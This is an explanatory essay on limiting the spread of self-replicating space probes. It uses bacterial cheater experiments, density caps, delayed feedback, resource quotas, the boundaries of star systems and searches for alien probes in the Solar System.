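If mutants start at one in a million and have a 10 percent advantage (s = 0.1), they equal the normal type in number when e^(0.1n) reaches a million, after about 138 generations. (The answer is 145 if the 10 percent means exactly 1.1 times as many descendants in each generation.) The mutants make up less than 1 percent of the population for the first 92 generations, two-thirds of that time, so an inspector who checked a few dozen individuals would probably find no mutants.

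At the growth rate measured in the Caltech cultures, 138 generations take about four days. But a mutant immune to the killer protein has far more than a 10 percent advantage, because at the steady density normal cells die as fast as they divide while immune cells keep multiplying. Starting from one in a million, immune cells would equal normal cells in number after about 16 hours. Since escape took days, such mutants must have been much rarer at first, or only partly immune.

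A probe that ignores a density cap is more like the immune cell. Once a region is full, the probes that obey the cap stop copying themselves and their number stays constant, so a mutant lineage that doubles every cycle grows from one in a million to half the total in only 20 cycles. With the REPRO design's 1,550-year cycle, that takes 31,000 years, if the mutants can still find material and places to settle. The 138-generation figure applies to a milder fault, such as one that makes a probe copy itself slightly faster than it should.

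### Cheaters in *Pseudomonas*

Biologists have studied natural cheaters most closely in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects burns and the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It uses quorum sensing to control when it releases proteases, enzymes that break protein down into pieces small enough to absorb. The enzymes work outside the cell, so neighbouring cells can also absorb the pieces. A protein called LasR detects the quorum-sensing signal, and a cell with a broken *lasR* gene saves the energy and material needed to make proteases but can still feed on the pieces that other cells' enzymes release.

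Diggle, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperation and conflict in quorum-sensing bacterial populations*, grew normal cells together with such mutants in a liquid whose only food was protein. They gave the mutants genes that made them glow and used the light to measure their numbers. According to Discover's *Cooperating bacteria are vulnerable to slackers*, mutants that could not respond to the signal rose from 1 percent of the population to 45 percent in two days. Mutants that could respond but did not make the signal rose from 3 percent to 66 percent. The ratio of mutants to normal cells grew about eightyfold in the first case and sixtyfold in the second. Both kinds of mutant grew poorly when alone in the same liquid.

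Cheaters also arise on their own in cultures of normal cells. In another 2007 experiment, Kelsi Sandoz and colleagues grew normal cells on protein. After 12 days they found colonies that made very little protease, all with mutations in a key quorum-sensing gene, and within 20 days these cheaters made up 40 percent of the cultures. As the cheaters became more common, their advantage shrank and the whole population grew more slowly. Discover reports that with enough cheaters the signal became too dilute and the population crashed, although in most cultures further mutations restored protease production in time.

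Because the cheaters' advantage shrinks, the takeover formula, which keeps s constant, exaggerates how far they spread. *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Feng, Kostylev and colleagues, 2019) measured the change directly. *lasR* mutants that started at 1 percent of the population reached 24 percent in a day, so their ratio to normal cells grew about 5.6-fold every 12 hours. Mutants that started at 10 percent reached only 17 percent in 12 hours, a 1.8-fold increase in the ratio. In longer experiments, according to the review *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions*, *lasR* mutants appear in fewer than 100 generations and level off at 25 to 50 percent of the population, probably because the normal cells police them.

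In the *Pseudomonas* experiments, *lasR* mutants levelled off at about half the population. They need normal cells to feed them, so they do worse as those cells become scarce. A probe that ignored a density cap would not have this limit, because it could mine and build by itself, and neighbours that obeyed the cap would help it only by leaving material unused. The experiments are good evidence that cheaters appear quickly and spread from small numbers, but they give no reason to expect mutant probes to stop at the same share.

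### Remedies that work for a while

If the same gene controls both a shared good and something the cell needs for itself, a mutant that loses the gene loses both. Ajai Dandekar and colleagues tested this in 2012 by adding adenosine, another source of food, to the protein. A cell needs the enzyme Nuh to use adenosine. Nuh stays inside the cell, and LasR controls it too. With adenosine present, *lasR* mutants remained much rarer than with protein alone.

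Other researchers suggested a simpler explanation, that the bacteria might have adapted to live on adenosine and stopped relying on the protein, which would leave little cooperation to exploit. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with mutants starting at 1 and 10 percent, and the mutants failed to spread from either level when adenosine was present. They also used a strain with ten copies of the gene for Nuh, in which *lasR* mutants grew on adenosine as well as normal cells did when each was alone. When the two were grown together, normal cells still held the mutants back, and the team could not explain how. The remedy clearly works in these conditions, but losing a private benefit cannot be the whole reason, since the mutants in that strain could still use adenosine.

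Builders could apply the same idea by making the density check part of a component that a probe needs in order to copy itself, such as the one that decodes its building instructions. Tipler's tightly integrated control program has this form. The protection is incomplete, because a fault that raised the cap from five probes to five million would leave the component working and the probe still able to copy itself.

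Spare copies of a control gene offer limited protection. *Novel dual regulatory roles of RpoA in quorum sensing regulation* describes a *Pseudomonas* strain given an extra copy of *lasR* so that a single mutation could not disable the gene completely. Cells that made no protease still appeared by day 20. Quorum sensing depends on many other genes, and the study identifies a further regulator among them, the gene for a part of the enzyme that reads DNA. A probe with six copies of its density rule would likewise still be vulnerable to a fault in its receiver, its clock or the program that reads the rule.

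Some natural strains resist cheaters better than the standard laboratory strain does. *Challenging the paradigm* reports that in one of two strains from people with cystic fibrosis, cells that made no protease appeared slowly, never became common and caused no collapse. *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing* describes a strain that keeps *lasR* mutants rare with the help of a virus it carries, even though it does not make cyanide, a poison that normal cells of the laboratory strain use against these mutants. But resistance is not always permanent. In *Identification of PilD mutants reveals the iterative social evolution in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, researchers began with a strain that lacked *lasR* and two other regulators but still cooperated, and new cheaters arose through mutations in a different gene. The study describes a population that alternates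 between cooperation and cheating as mutations accumulate.

Diggle and colleagues found that cheaters also did worse when interacting cells tended to be close relatives, because their neighbours were then mostly other cheaters. Probes would settle near their parents, so they would be surrounded by relatives too. But kinship restrains cheaters only if they have to live with the shortage they cause, and mutant probes that had exhausted one region could launch copies to the next.

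In 2019, Michael Liao and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego instead replaced the bacteria before mutants could take over. They built three strains of *E. coli*, each able to kill one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. All three carried a circuit that bursts the cells at a threshold density. When the circuit in one strain begins to fail, an operator can add the strain that kills it, which removes the mutants along with the rest and restores a working circuit. *Synthetic biologists extend functional life of cancer fighting circuitry in microbes* (2019) describes a version of the experiment in which the researchers mixed the strains beforehand and let them compete until only one remained in each chamber of the device. The method also worked in larger wells, according to UC San Diego, but the team had not yet tried it in live animals.

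The replacements have to arrive before the mutants become common. If mutants start at one in a million and have a 10 percent advantage, replacing the strain every 90 generations would keep them below 1 percent. Someone has to supply each new strain, and it has to be able to kill the old one, including its mutants. For probes, this would mean repeatedly sending armed replacements to every settled system, and any replacement that malfunctioned would be more dangerous than the probe it was sent to remove.

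The Caltech team suggested another reason why natural systems seem to last longer than engineered ones. In *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, some cells burst when the population is dense, and the survivors take up the released DNA. A mutation that disabled the whole signalling network would deprive the cell of that opportunity. In the engineered circuit, a dying cell gains nothing and leaves behind nothing that depends on the circuit, so any mutation that disables the circuit is an advantage.

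### Five probes per cubic parsec

A popular suggestion is that probes should stop copying at a set density, such as five per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). Near the Sun there is roughly one star system in every ten cubic parsecs, so this limit would permit about 50 probes per system, or some five trillion in a galaxy of 10^11 stars if the same ratio held throughout. Exploration alone would require only one probe per system, a fiftieth of the cap.

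The density of stars varies too much for a single cap per cubic parsec to suit the whole Galaxy. The centre of a dense star cluster can hold a thousand or more stars per cubic parsec, so five probes in that volume would have at least 200 stars each. A cap per star would adjust to the local density, but every probe would need a count of the stars around it and a rule for double and triple systems.

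With a cap of five probes per cubic parsec, the number of probes allowed also depends on the volume over which each probe counts. A ball of one cubic parsec has a radius of two light-years. A probe near the Sun that searched only this ball would find no other star, since the nearest is 4.2 light-years away, and would allow five probes in and around the Solar System. If it searched a ball with a radius of ten parsecs, which holds about 420 star systems, it would allow 21,000 probes, or 50 per system. Two builders could therefore adopt the same cap and differ by a factor of ten in the number of probes they allow per system.

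A larger ball gives a more representative density but relies on older information. Ten parsecs is a modest compromise, since signals from the edge take only 33 years to arrive. Over much greater distances, the delay can make the rule unstable.

### What a delayed count does

Ecologists describe a population that responds to its own past density with the delayed logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t − T)/K)

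Here N is the current population, K is the cap, r is the growth rate when space is plentiful, and N(t − T) is the population T years ago. With no delay, the population rises smoothly to K and stays there. With a delay, it keeps growing after it passes K, because it is responding to an earlier count that was still below K. When it later shrinks, it falls below K because the earlier count was still above K.

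Whether these swings fade depends on r multiplied by T. Close to the cap, let x be the difference between N and K. The equation then reduces to

dx/dt = −r · x(t − T)

A swing of constant size has the form x = cos(rt). Its slope is −r sin(rt), which is −r times the wave's value a quarter of a cycle earlier. The delay T must therefore be a quarter of a cycle, so rT = π/2, or about 1.57. If rT is between 1/e (about 0.37) and π/2, the swings die out. Below 1/e there are no swings, and above π/2 they continue indefinitely.

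For a population that doubles every 500 years, r is 0.693/500, or about 0.0014 a year. Persistent swings begin at a delay of about 1,100 years, and each full swing then takes about 4,500 years. If light travel were the only source of delay, probes could use counts from up to about 1,100 light-years away before persistent swings began. To avoid any overshoot, the delay would have to stay below about 265 years.

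The equation assumes that a population above its cap shrinks. Populations of bacteria with a killer gene do shrink, but probes that only stop copying would stay above the cap until they wore out. Suppose probes copy at full speed while the count they receive is below K, and stop as soon as it reaches K. The population then ends at K · e^(rT), because the count is T years old when it arrives and the population has kept growing in the meantime. The table compares the two rules for a doubling time of 500 years.

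| Delay in years | rT | With deaths: delayed logistic equation | Without deaths: final population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | Smooth approach to the cap | 1.15 times the cap |
| 500 | 0.69 | Overshoot, then swings that fade | 2 times the cap |
| 1,100 | about 1.5 | Close to the limit; swings fade very slowly | 4.6 times the cap |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | Persistent swings | 16 times the cap |

Much of the delay could come from construction. If only finished factories switched on a beacon, a REPRO factory's decision to copy would not affect the count until 1,050 years later, after construction, flight and the growth of the new factory. The population doubles only every 1,550 years, so the swings would fade, but a lineage without deaths would still end 60 percent above its cap. If each parent announced a copy when it started work, the delay within ten parsecs would fall to 33 years, and the lineage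 would end about 1.5 percent above its cap. The announcement would have to expire if the copy never arrived, or lost probes would still be counted.

Probes that could destroy themselves when their region was overcrowded would remove the permanent excess. But every mutant without the mechanism would have the same advantage as immune bacteria, and a false signal could destroy working probes instead of only stopping them from copying.

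### How far better copying would help

Probes could copy their instructions far more accurately than cells do. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, considered how to limit copying errors in self-replicating machines on the Moon. They put the error rate for copying human DNA at about one in 10^8, and that of ordinary spacecraft communications at about one bit in 10^6. Space systems routinely achieve one in 10^9, and Ellery and Eiben consider one in 10^15 desirable for replicators.

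Error correction adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can find and repair damage. A simple version stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. More efficient codes add check bits calculated from blocks of data, and engineers can nest one code inside another. The resources needed grow in proportion to the number of zeros in the error rate, so each further tenfold reduction in errors takes fairly few extra resources.

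Suppose that a probe's density rule is stored in 10,000 bits and that an error in any one of them would disable it. At one error in 10^9 bits, about ten of a million new probes would have a faulty rule, as would about a million of 10^11 new probes. At one error in 10^15 bits, the expected number of faulty probes would be 0.00001 in the smaller population and one in the larger. By the takeover arithmetic, one faulty probe may be enough for a takeover, but another layer of coding could make even one unlikely.

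Accurate copying protects only the information. It would not repair a receiver that had lost sensitivity, correct a mistake in the original design or stop a probe from rewriting its own program. Ellery and Eiben therefore also recommend fixing the machines' neural networks in advance so that they cannot learn. They discuss designing the instructions so that any mutation leaves the machine unable to copy itself. They are unsure whether error correction stops evolution altogether. One interpretation they offer is that it only slows evolution, because errors will eventually appear if the population grows large enough. They warn against proposals to let such machines learn or evolve within set bounds, arguing that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it gives an illusion of safety.

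One of Ellery and Eiben's safeguards conflicts with a density cap. They would let replicators receive messages but not send them to one another, so that they could not pool their computing power. Such machines would have no signal for measuring their own density. A beacon that could transmit only a fixed identifying signal might satisfy both aims, provided that no fault or later redesign allowed it to carry anything else.

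## Where a star system ends and what it contains: the proposal to use one-eighth of the Solar System

Copy permits and density caps limit the number of probes, whereas a resource quota limits the material they use. The most detailed argument for such a quota in space is about human industry. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), by the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the ethicist Tony Milligan, proposes that people develop at most one-eighth of the Solar System. A probe could follow the same rule, but it would first have to determine where a star system ends and how much material it contains.

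### Why one-eighth

Elvis started from the asteroid belt, where one-eighth of the iron is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore. According to Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Elvis hoped that much iron would last about 10,000 years, but the calculation gave 400.

The calculation assumes that use grows by 3.5 percent a year, roughly the growth in iron use since the industrial revolution. At that rate, annual use doubles every 20 years, and after 400 years it is about 950,000 times what it was at the start. The total used to date also doubles every 20 years, so people use as much in each 20-year period as in all earlier history. By year 300 they would have used about 0.4 percent of the belt. They would reach one-eighth around year 400, a quarter around year 420, half around year 440, and the whole belt by about year 460.

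A society that noticed the problem at one-eighth would therefore have three doublings, or 60 years, to stop the growth of an economy that would by then be around a million times larger than today's. Elvis adds that companies making huge profits from mining would resist. The Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has about 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt, but that would sustain only another 110 years of growth. Using everything in the Solar System except the Sun would extend the growth by only about 400 years.

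### Objections to the fraction

Long-range forecasts of exponential growth have a poor record. Scientific American cites an 1894 prediction that horse manure would bury London's streets nine feet deep within about fifty years. Cars made that prediction irrelevant. Elvis and Milligan reply that resources in space are limited even if their assumed growth rate is wrong. Milligan points out that North America also seemed inexhaustible in the 19th century.

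The growth rate matters more to the fraction than this reply suggests. If use grows by a share g each year and stopping takes t years, the stock lasts until growth stops only if people start to stop before they have used a share

f = (1 + g)^(−t)

With growth of 3.5 percent a year (g = 0.035) and 60 years of warning (t = 60), f is about one-eighth. If growth were 1 percent a year, people could use 55 percent and still have 60 years of warning. One-eighth is therefore a reasonable limit for a fast-growing economy that is slow to change course, but very cautious for a slow-growing one.

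Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer who has worked on environmental protection for other worlds, told Scientific American that the proposal is "fantastic" as a general posture but that it is too early to put a number on it. Milligan calls it an invitation to dialogue and wants to see whether it looks better than rival principles. Recycling would make the supply last longer, though people living in space stations might object to having their homes dismantled for scrap. Milligan also doubts that people in a century or two will follow today's reasoning, but notes that many great projects have taken several generations.

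Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, criticises the idea of wilderness in space policy more generally. Likavčan sees the Solar System as a construction site that includes Earth and its life, treats conservation as one way of building, and prefers practical protocols to absolute prohibitions. The one-eighth limit can still be defended against this criticism because the argument about stopping time doesn't require untouched rock to have value in itself. Likavčan also discusses a stricter principle, Woodruff Sullivan's rule against physically harming any planetary body, which would set the quota at zero.

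For probes, the case for a wide margin depends on who decides when to stop. A factory with a programmed limit could stop as soon as it reached it, so it would need a margin only for measurement errors. A factory that had to ask its builders would need a much wider margin. The machinery of a growing REPRO factory increases by about 1.3 percent a year, and a reply from builders 100 light-years away takes 200 years. To get the reply before it ran out of material, the factory would have to ask when it had used about 7 percent of the material.

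### One-eighth of what?

A probe would need a fixed list of what the stock includes, but Elvis and Milligan leave open whether it includes the surfaces of Mars and the Moon, or the gas and metal-rich cores of the giant planets. They also allow trade-offs. For example, settlers who needed more than one-eighth of Mars might agree to protect a larger share of the asteroid belt in return.

Menichella (2026) compiled current estimates for such a list in *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*. The Sun has about 99.86 percent of the Solar System's mass. In the table, one Earth mass is 5.97 × 10^24 kg, and the last column compares each quota with the mass of the asteroid belt. Astronomers infer the existence of the Oort cloud, a vast shell of comets around the Sun, from the comets that fall inward.

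| Stock | Mass (Earth masses) | Uncertainty | One-eighth of it, in asteroid belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 333,000 | Under 0.1 percent | 104 million |
| Giant planets | 444.6 | Under 0.01 percent | 139,000 |
| Rocky planets | 2.07 | About 0.05 percent | 650 |
| Moons | 0.108 | Under 1 percent | 34 |
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | 0.00032 to 0.00048 | 0.125 |
| Kuiper belt, main part | 0.02 | 0.014 to 0.026 | 6 |
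| Oort cloud | About 10 | 1 to 100 | 3,100 |
| Everything except the Sun | 462 | 451 to 515 | 144,500 |

Which material the quota counts matters far more than what fraction it allows. One-eighth of everything except the Sun is about 58 Earth masses, but all the rocky planets, moons, asteroids and comets total only about 12. A lineage could therefore dismantle every solid body in the Solar System, including Earth, and use only about a fifth of its quota.

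A quota for the asteroid belt alone is much smaller but can still allow drastic changes. One-eighth of the belt is slightly more than the mass of Vesta, its second most massive asteroid, so a lineage could use up Vesta. Or it could remove every asteroid except the 301 largest, since all the others make up less than 5 percent of the belt's mass. A rule that protected chosen places, such as the planetary parks that Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have proposed, would prevent such losses. A probe could follow this rule with a map.

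### How well anyone knows the stock

Astronomers calculate the mass of the asteroid belt from its pull on the planets. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, used about 800,000 observations from 1913 to 2015, including radio measurements of the distance to spacecraft near Mars, accurate to about a metre. They estimated the belt's mass at 0.0004008 Earth masses, or 2.39 × 10^21 kg, with an error of less than 1 percent. Their error for the Kuiper belt was 15 percent. Menichella allows wider margins for both. A newly arrived probe would have no such record of observations, but it could collect one during the centuries its factory took to grow.

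The first estimates of the belt's mass were much less accurate. A 1990 study, which Pitjeva and Pitjev cite, put it at about 4.6 times the current estimate, and a one-eighth quota based on that figure would have allowed miners to take 57 percent of the belt.

The Oort cloud's mass is harder to estimate because nobody has seen a comet while it was there. *Dynamical Population of Comet Reservoirs* (2022) starts from about three new comets a year that are bright enough and come close enough to the Sun to be counted, and uses simulations to calculate that the cloud contains 700 to 800 billion such bodies. *The Orbit and Size-Frequency Distribution of Long Period Comets Observed by Pan-STARRS1* (2019) scales up from the number of comets that come within 10 astronomical units (AU) of the Sun, where one AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. It multiplies that number by about 740 using one method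 and about 2,250 using another, so the resulting masses differ by a factor of three.

*Interstellar Objects in the Solar System* (2024) notes that astronomers rarely know the size of these comets to within a factor of two, which adds a further error because doubling a comet's diameter multiplies its mass by eight. Menichella traced 98 percent of the uncertainty in the total to the inner part of the cloud and found no mass estimate for that part based on direct observation. Menichella's middle value is about 7 Earth masses, while *On the coincidence between the close passage of HD7977 and the Pliocene-Pleistocene* (2025) gives a few tens. A builder who wants a quota that a probe can check would do better to leave the Oort cloud out of the stock.

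### A small share can be a very large number of probes

One percent of the asteroid belt sounds like a strict quota. It amounts to 2.4 × 10^19 kg, and Freitas put the non-fuel mass of a REPRO at 5.6 × 10^8 kg:

2.4 × 10^19 kg ÷ 5.6 × 10^8 kg ≈ 43 billion probes

A single factory building one probe every 500 years would need about 21 trillion years to make that many, so the quota would limit the population only if the factories multiplied. The calculation assumes that the belt contains the right elements in the right proportions, but a scarce element might run out much sooner.

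The quota also leaves out fuel, but 43 billion probes would use less than half a percent of the supply in a typical gas giant. Freitas suggested that a probe could take everything it needs, including fuel, from one comet 50 to 100 km across. A quota on the belt would not limit a lineage that mined comets instead.

To limit a system to ten probes by capping the share of the belt they can use, a builder would have to set the cap at about two trillionths of the belt's mass. The error in the best estimate of that mass is billions of times larger than this share. A fixed allowance of 5.6 million tonnes would be simpler, because a factory can measure how much it digs without knowing the mass of the belt.

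### The baseline problem

A share also depends on when someone measures the stock. Suppose that several lineages reach the same belt one after another, and that each takes 10 percent of what it finds. The first takes 10 percent of the original belt, the second 9 percent and the third 8.1 percent. If S₀ is the original stock and each visitor takes a share q, then after n visits the remaining stock is

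S = S₀ · (1 − q)^n

If each visitor takes a tenth of what remains (q = 0.1), 9.8 percent of the original amount is left after 22 visits, even though every visitor has obeyed the rule. Less than a tenth is left after 18 visits if each takes one-eighth, and after 230 visits even if each takes only 1 percent.

Basing the quota on the original stock helps only if all visitors share one allowance. If each newcomer may take 10 percent of the original belt, the belt is gone after ten visits. A shared limit of 10 percent preserves the other 90 percent, but every visitor then needs a record of the original mass and of how much earlier visitors took. That record must come from a reliable source, because doubling the recorded original mass would double the allowance.

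Without a record, a visitor could not easily tell from the asteroids how much had already been mined. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* suggests that traces of asteroid mining by probes would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. A thin belt is also poor evidence of mining. According to Menichella, the asteroid belt was once 150 to 250 times as massive as it is now, and Jupiter's gravity scattered most of the lost material. One-eighth of that early belt would be about 20 to 30 times the belt's present mass, so the rule has to specify the date at which the "original" mass is measured.

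A fixed tonnage per visitor avoids most of this difficulty. If each visitor took only the 5.6 million tonnes needed for ten probes, a billion visits would use about 0.2 percent of the belt.

### Where the Sun's territory ends

McDowell (2018), in *The Edge of Space*, calls the outer edge of the Solar System "controversial". Physicists who study the solar wind put it at the heliopause, where the wind meets the gas between the stars, about 122 AU from the Sun. Astronomers who study orbits point to objects still bound to the Sun at about 200,000 AU, or just over three light-years. Using the heliopause as the edge excludes the whole Oort cloud.

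The usual gravitational limit comes from the Galaxy's tide. The Galaxy pulls slightly harder on the near side of a star system than on the far side, and this difference stretches the system. The stretching force grows in proportion to the distance r from the star, while the star's own pull falls with the square of r. Jiang and Tremaine (2009), in *The Evolution of Wide Binary Stars*, give the balance between them, including the effect of the system's orbit around the Galaxy:

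GM/r² = 4ΩA·r, so r = [GM/(4ΩA)]^(1/3)

G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the star or stars, Ω is the rate at which they circle the Galaxy, and A measures how quickly that rate changes with distance from the Galaxy's centre. For two stars like the Sun, the radius r is 1.7 parsecs. The radius grows with the cube root of the mass, so for the Sun alone it is about 1.35 parsecs, or 4.4 light-years. A star with one-eighth of the Sun's mass would have half that radius.

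Other models of the Galaxy give different answers. Belbruno and Green (2024), in *Permanent Capture into the Solar System*, calculate 3.81 light-years. Leaving out dark matter would raise their figure to about 12, but they consider that unrealistic. *On the local and global properties of the gravitational spheres of influence* (2020) gives 2.82 light-years. A sphere with a radius of 4.4 light-years has nearly four times the volume of one with a radius of 2.82, so two builders who both chose "the tidal radius" could still disagree about most of the territory. They could also disagree about the stock, because astronomers usually treat the tidal radius as the outer edge of the Oort cloud (*Oort cloud Ecology II*, 2021).

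The radius is an approximate boundary. *Tidal Tails of Galactic Open Clusters* (2026) warns against using it to separate members of a star cluster from non-members with certainty, and the same caution applies to a single star.

### Neighbours, visitors and planets without a star

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, just inside the Sun's tidal radius of 4.4 light-years. Its companions Alpha Centauri A and B together have about twice the Sun's mass and a tidal radius of about 5.5 light-years, which includes the Sun. The formula considers only one system and the Galaxy, so neighbouring spheres can overlap. A probe that applied it literally would count a factory at Alpha Centauri as an occupant of the Solar System, and a comet halfway between the two systems would count towards both quotas. If each object instead belonged to whichever system pulled on it more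 strongly, the Solar System would extend only about 1.8 light-years towards Alpha Centauri.

Proxima raises a second question, which is whether it forms one system with Alpha Centauri. It lies about 13,000 AU from the pair, only 4 percent of their tidal radius, but being close is not enough. An object is bound to a star when its energy of motion is too small for it to escape:

v²/2 − GM/r < 0

At Proxima's distance from the pair, the escape speed is about half a kilometre per second, so astronomers had to measure Proxima's speed relative to the pair more precisely than that. They now think Proxima orbits the pair about once every half a million years. Under a limit of one probe per system, the three stars would share one probe.

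Gliese 710, a star with about half the Sun's mass, is the opposite case. In about 1.3 million years it will pass the Sun at a distance of about 10,000 AU, closer than Proxima is to Alpha Centauri today. It will be travelling at about 14 kilometres per second, more than twenty times the escape speed at that distance. A distance rule would count it as part of the Solar System for nearly 200,000 years, although it would never be gravitationally bound to the Sun.

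Such a star can pull comets out of the Oort cloud and send others toward the planets, so it is also uncertain which comets belong to the system. A comet shower after a close pass may bring up to 20 times the usual number of comets into the inner Solar System, according to *On the coincidence between the close passage of HD7977 and the Pliocene-Pleistocene*.

Material also enters and leaves the Solar System without the influence of a passing star. *A halo of trapped interstellar matter surrounding the solar system* (Peñarrubia, 2022) describes the boundary with the Galaxy as "blurred". The Galaxy's tide can slow a passing object until the Sun captures it, and can later pull it free. Peñarrubia estimates that about ten million objects like 'Oumuamua, the first known visitor from another star, are bound to the Sun within about 20,000 AU at any time. In the simulations, some objects stayed for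 one pass, others for several orbits, and some alternated between bound and unbound, but none stayed permanently. Belbruno and Green found that permanent capture is possible in a simplified model with all motion in one plane, but only on a sparse set of paths.

Captured rocks would barely change a quota. Ten million of them, at a million tonnes each, would add only a few millionths of the asteroid belt's mass. But Belbruno and Green also consider planets that drift through the Galaxy without a star, and capturing one planet of Earth's mass would add the mass of 2,500 asteroid belts. Before capture, such a planet belongs to no star system, so a lineage could consume all of it without breaking any rule written for star systems.

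### Distance, binding or a list

A builder could define a system by distance, by gravitational binding or by an entry in a catalogue. Each definition produces different mistakes.

| Definition | What the probe needs | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything within a set distance | Positions | Counts passing stars and close neighbours; gives the same comet to two systems |
| Everything bound to the star | Positions, speeds and masses | Misses craft that are passing or still arriving; changes its answer for distant objects |
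| Everything listed under a catalogue entry | An accurate, up-to-date list | Misses faint objects; splits one system into several or joins two |

A distance rule is the easiest to apply. Its main error is to count an empty system as occupied because a factory around a neighbouring star falls within the radius. A smaller radius makes this error less likely, but makes a probe more likely to miss an occupant in the Oort cloud.

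Gravitational binding is the best way to define which natural bodies near a star belong to its system, but it works badly for spacecraft because an arriving REPRO is not bound to its target until it has almost finished braking. If two arrived together and each counted only bound objects, both would classify the system as empty. An occupancy check therefore has to count incoming objects as well as bound ones.

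A catalogue ensures that all probes in a lineage divide stars into the same systems, which the other two definitions cannot guarantee. But astronomers make catalogues for other purposes. The Hipparcos star catalogue lists Alpha Centauri A, Alpha Centauri B and Proxima separately, so a rule of one probe per entry would send three probes to one system. Catalogues also go out of date. Jiang and Tremaine cite an estimate that two Sun-like stars about 31,000 AU apart have an even chance of separating within ten billion years. Most pairs that separate drift apart slowly, so they would still look like a single system long after they stopped being gravitationally bound. Another civilization's probes would also carry a different catalogue.

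The quota and the occupancy check can use different boundaries. For a quota, the builder could list the planets, moons and asteroids, give an allowance in tonnes for each, and forbid mining anywhere else. All of these bodies lie within about 50 AU of the Sun, so the quota would not depend on the Oort cloud or the tidal radius. An occupancy check has to extend beyond 50 AU, because another probe could be on a distant comet. A sphere reaching the Sun's tidal radius has about 170 billion times the volume of one reaching 50 AU.

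## Checking whether a star system is occupied: the search for probes in our own

A probe following an occupancy check has to decide whether anyone else is in the system it has reached. Nobody has done this for another star system, but people can try it on their own. Astronomers have studied the Solar System through telescopes for four centuries and sent spacecraft past every planet, so they know it far better than a newly arrived probe would know its target. In *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, Lazio (2026) tried to disprove the hypothesis that at least one piece of extraterrestrial technology is in the Solar System today. Lazio considered working and dead craft, in orbit and on the ground, and could not rule out any of them, so several probes could be here unrecognised.

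### How much people have searched

Freitas and Valdes, who designed the capped lineage of 1980, also looked for probes. They photographed the Earth-Moon libration points, five positions where the combined gravity of Earth and the Moon lets a craft keep its place with little fuel. A probe there could watch Earth for a very long time. Their telescope searches of the early 1980s found nothing, according to *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (Villarroel, Watters and colleagues, 2025).

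The libration points are among the easiest places to search. Reflected sunlight weakens with the square of an object's distance from the Sun, and again with the square of its distance from Earth. An object at the Moon's distance looks nearly 100 million times as bright as it would at 5 AU from both Earth and the Sun. But searching there provides little evidence about dead probes. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, point out that sunlight pressure would push an object 1 to 10 metres across out of position unless it had an engine.

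Probes could also sit on a planet, moon or asteroid. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, list the finest detail that spacecraft have mapped on each kind of body.

| Body | Finest detail mapped |
|---|---|
| Moon | 0.5 m |
| Mars | 1 m for 1 percent of the surface, 100 m for the rest |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Venus | 1 km |
| Asteroid belt | 410 m, for Ceres |
| Jupiter's moons | About 6 m, in narrow strips |
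| Saturn's moons | About 3 km |
| Uranus's moons | About 10 km |
| Neptune's moons | About 3 km, for a third of the surface |

Lazio gives finer figures for Venus and Saturn's moons, but a structure one kilometre across would still fill less than one pixel in images of almost all of those moons' surfaces. Spacecraft have never photographed most of the small bodies. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, propose looking for large, regular patterns like those human earthworks leave, which can remain visible from above for centuries.

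Images of the Moon can reveal an artefact only if someone examines them, and a complete map at half-metre resolution would contain more than 70 trillion pixels. Software that looks for unusual terrain has picked out the Apollo 15 lander, but Vidal and colleagues say that the lunar images have yet to be searched systematically. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, however, Ellery considers the maps of Earth and the Moon good enough to rule out artefacts on the surface, though not buried ones. That conclusion seems premature while most of the Moon's images are unexamined.

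### What a null result is worth

A search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a system is occupied, but by how much depends on how good the search was. Let p be the chance of occupancy before the search, and d the chance that the search would find an occupant if there were one. The search can find nothing because the system is empty, which has probability 1 − p, or because it missed an occupant, which has probability p(1 − d). The chance of occupancy after a null result is the second probability divided by the sum of the two:

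p(1 − d) / (1 − p + p(1 − d)) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the chance that the system was occupied was 50 percent before the search (p = 0.5), and the search finds nothing. If the search would detect an occupant 10 percent of the time (d = 0.1), the chance falls only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47 percent. If it would detect one 90 percent of the time (d = 0.9), the chance falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent.

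Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu applied an equivalent formula to the Solar System. They assumed that a probe would be 1 to 10 metres across, and that a search would find it wherever the images showed details smaller than the probe. The value of d is then the share of a region that people have searched in that much detail. The last column below applies the formula to their estimates, starting from 50 percent for each region.

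| Region | Share searched finely enough | Chance of occupancy after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70 to 100 percent | 0 to 23 percent |
| Moon | At most 50 percent | At least 33 percent |
| Mars | At most 10 percent | At least 47 percent |
| Asteroid and Kuiper belts | At most 0.1 percent | Almost 50 percent |

These figures depend on an assumed starting probability of 50 percent, so they can't be read as estimates of how likely alien probes are. That assumption is also less neutral than it looks, because if each of the four regions independently has a 50 percent chance of being occupied, there is already a 94 percent chance, before any search, that at least one is occupied.

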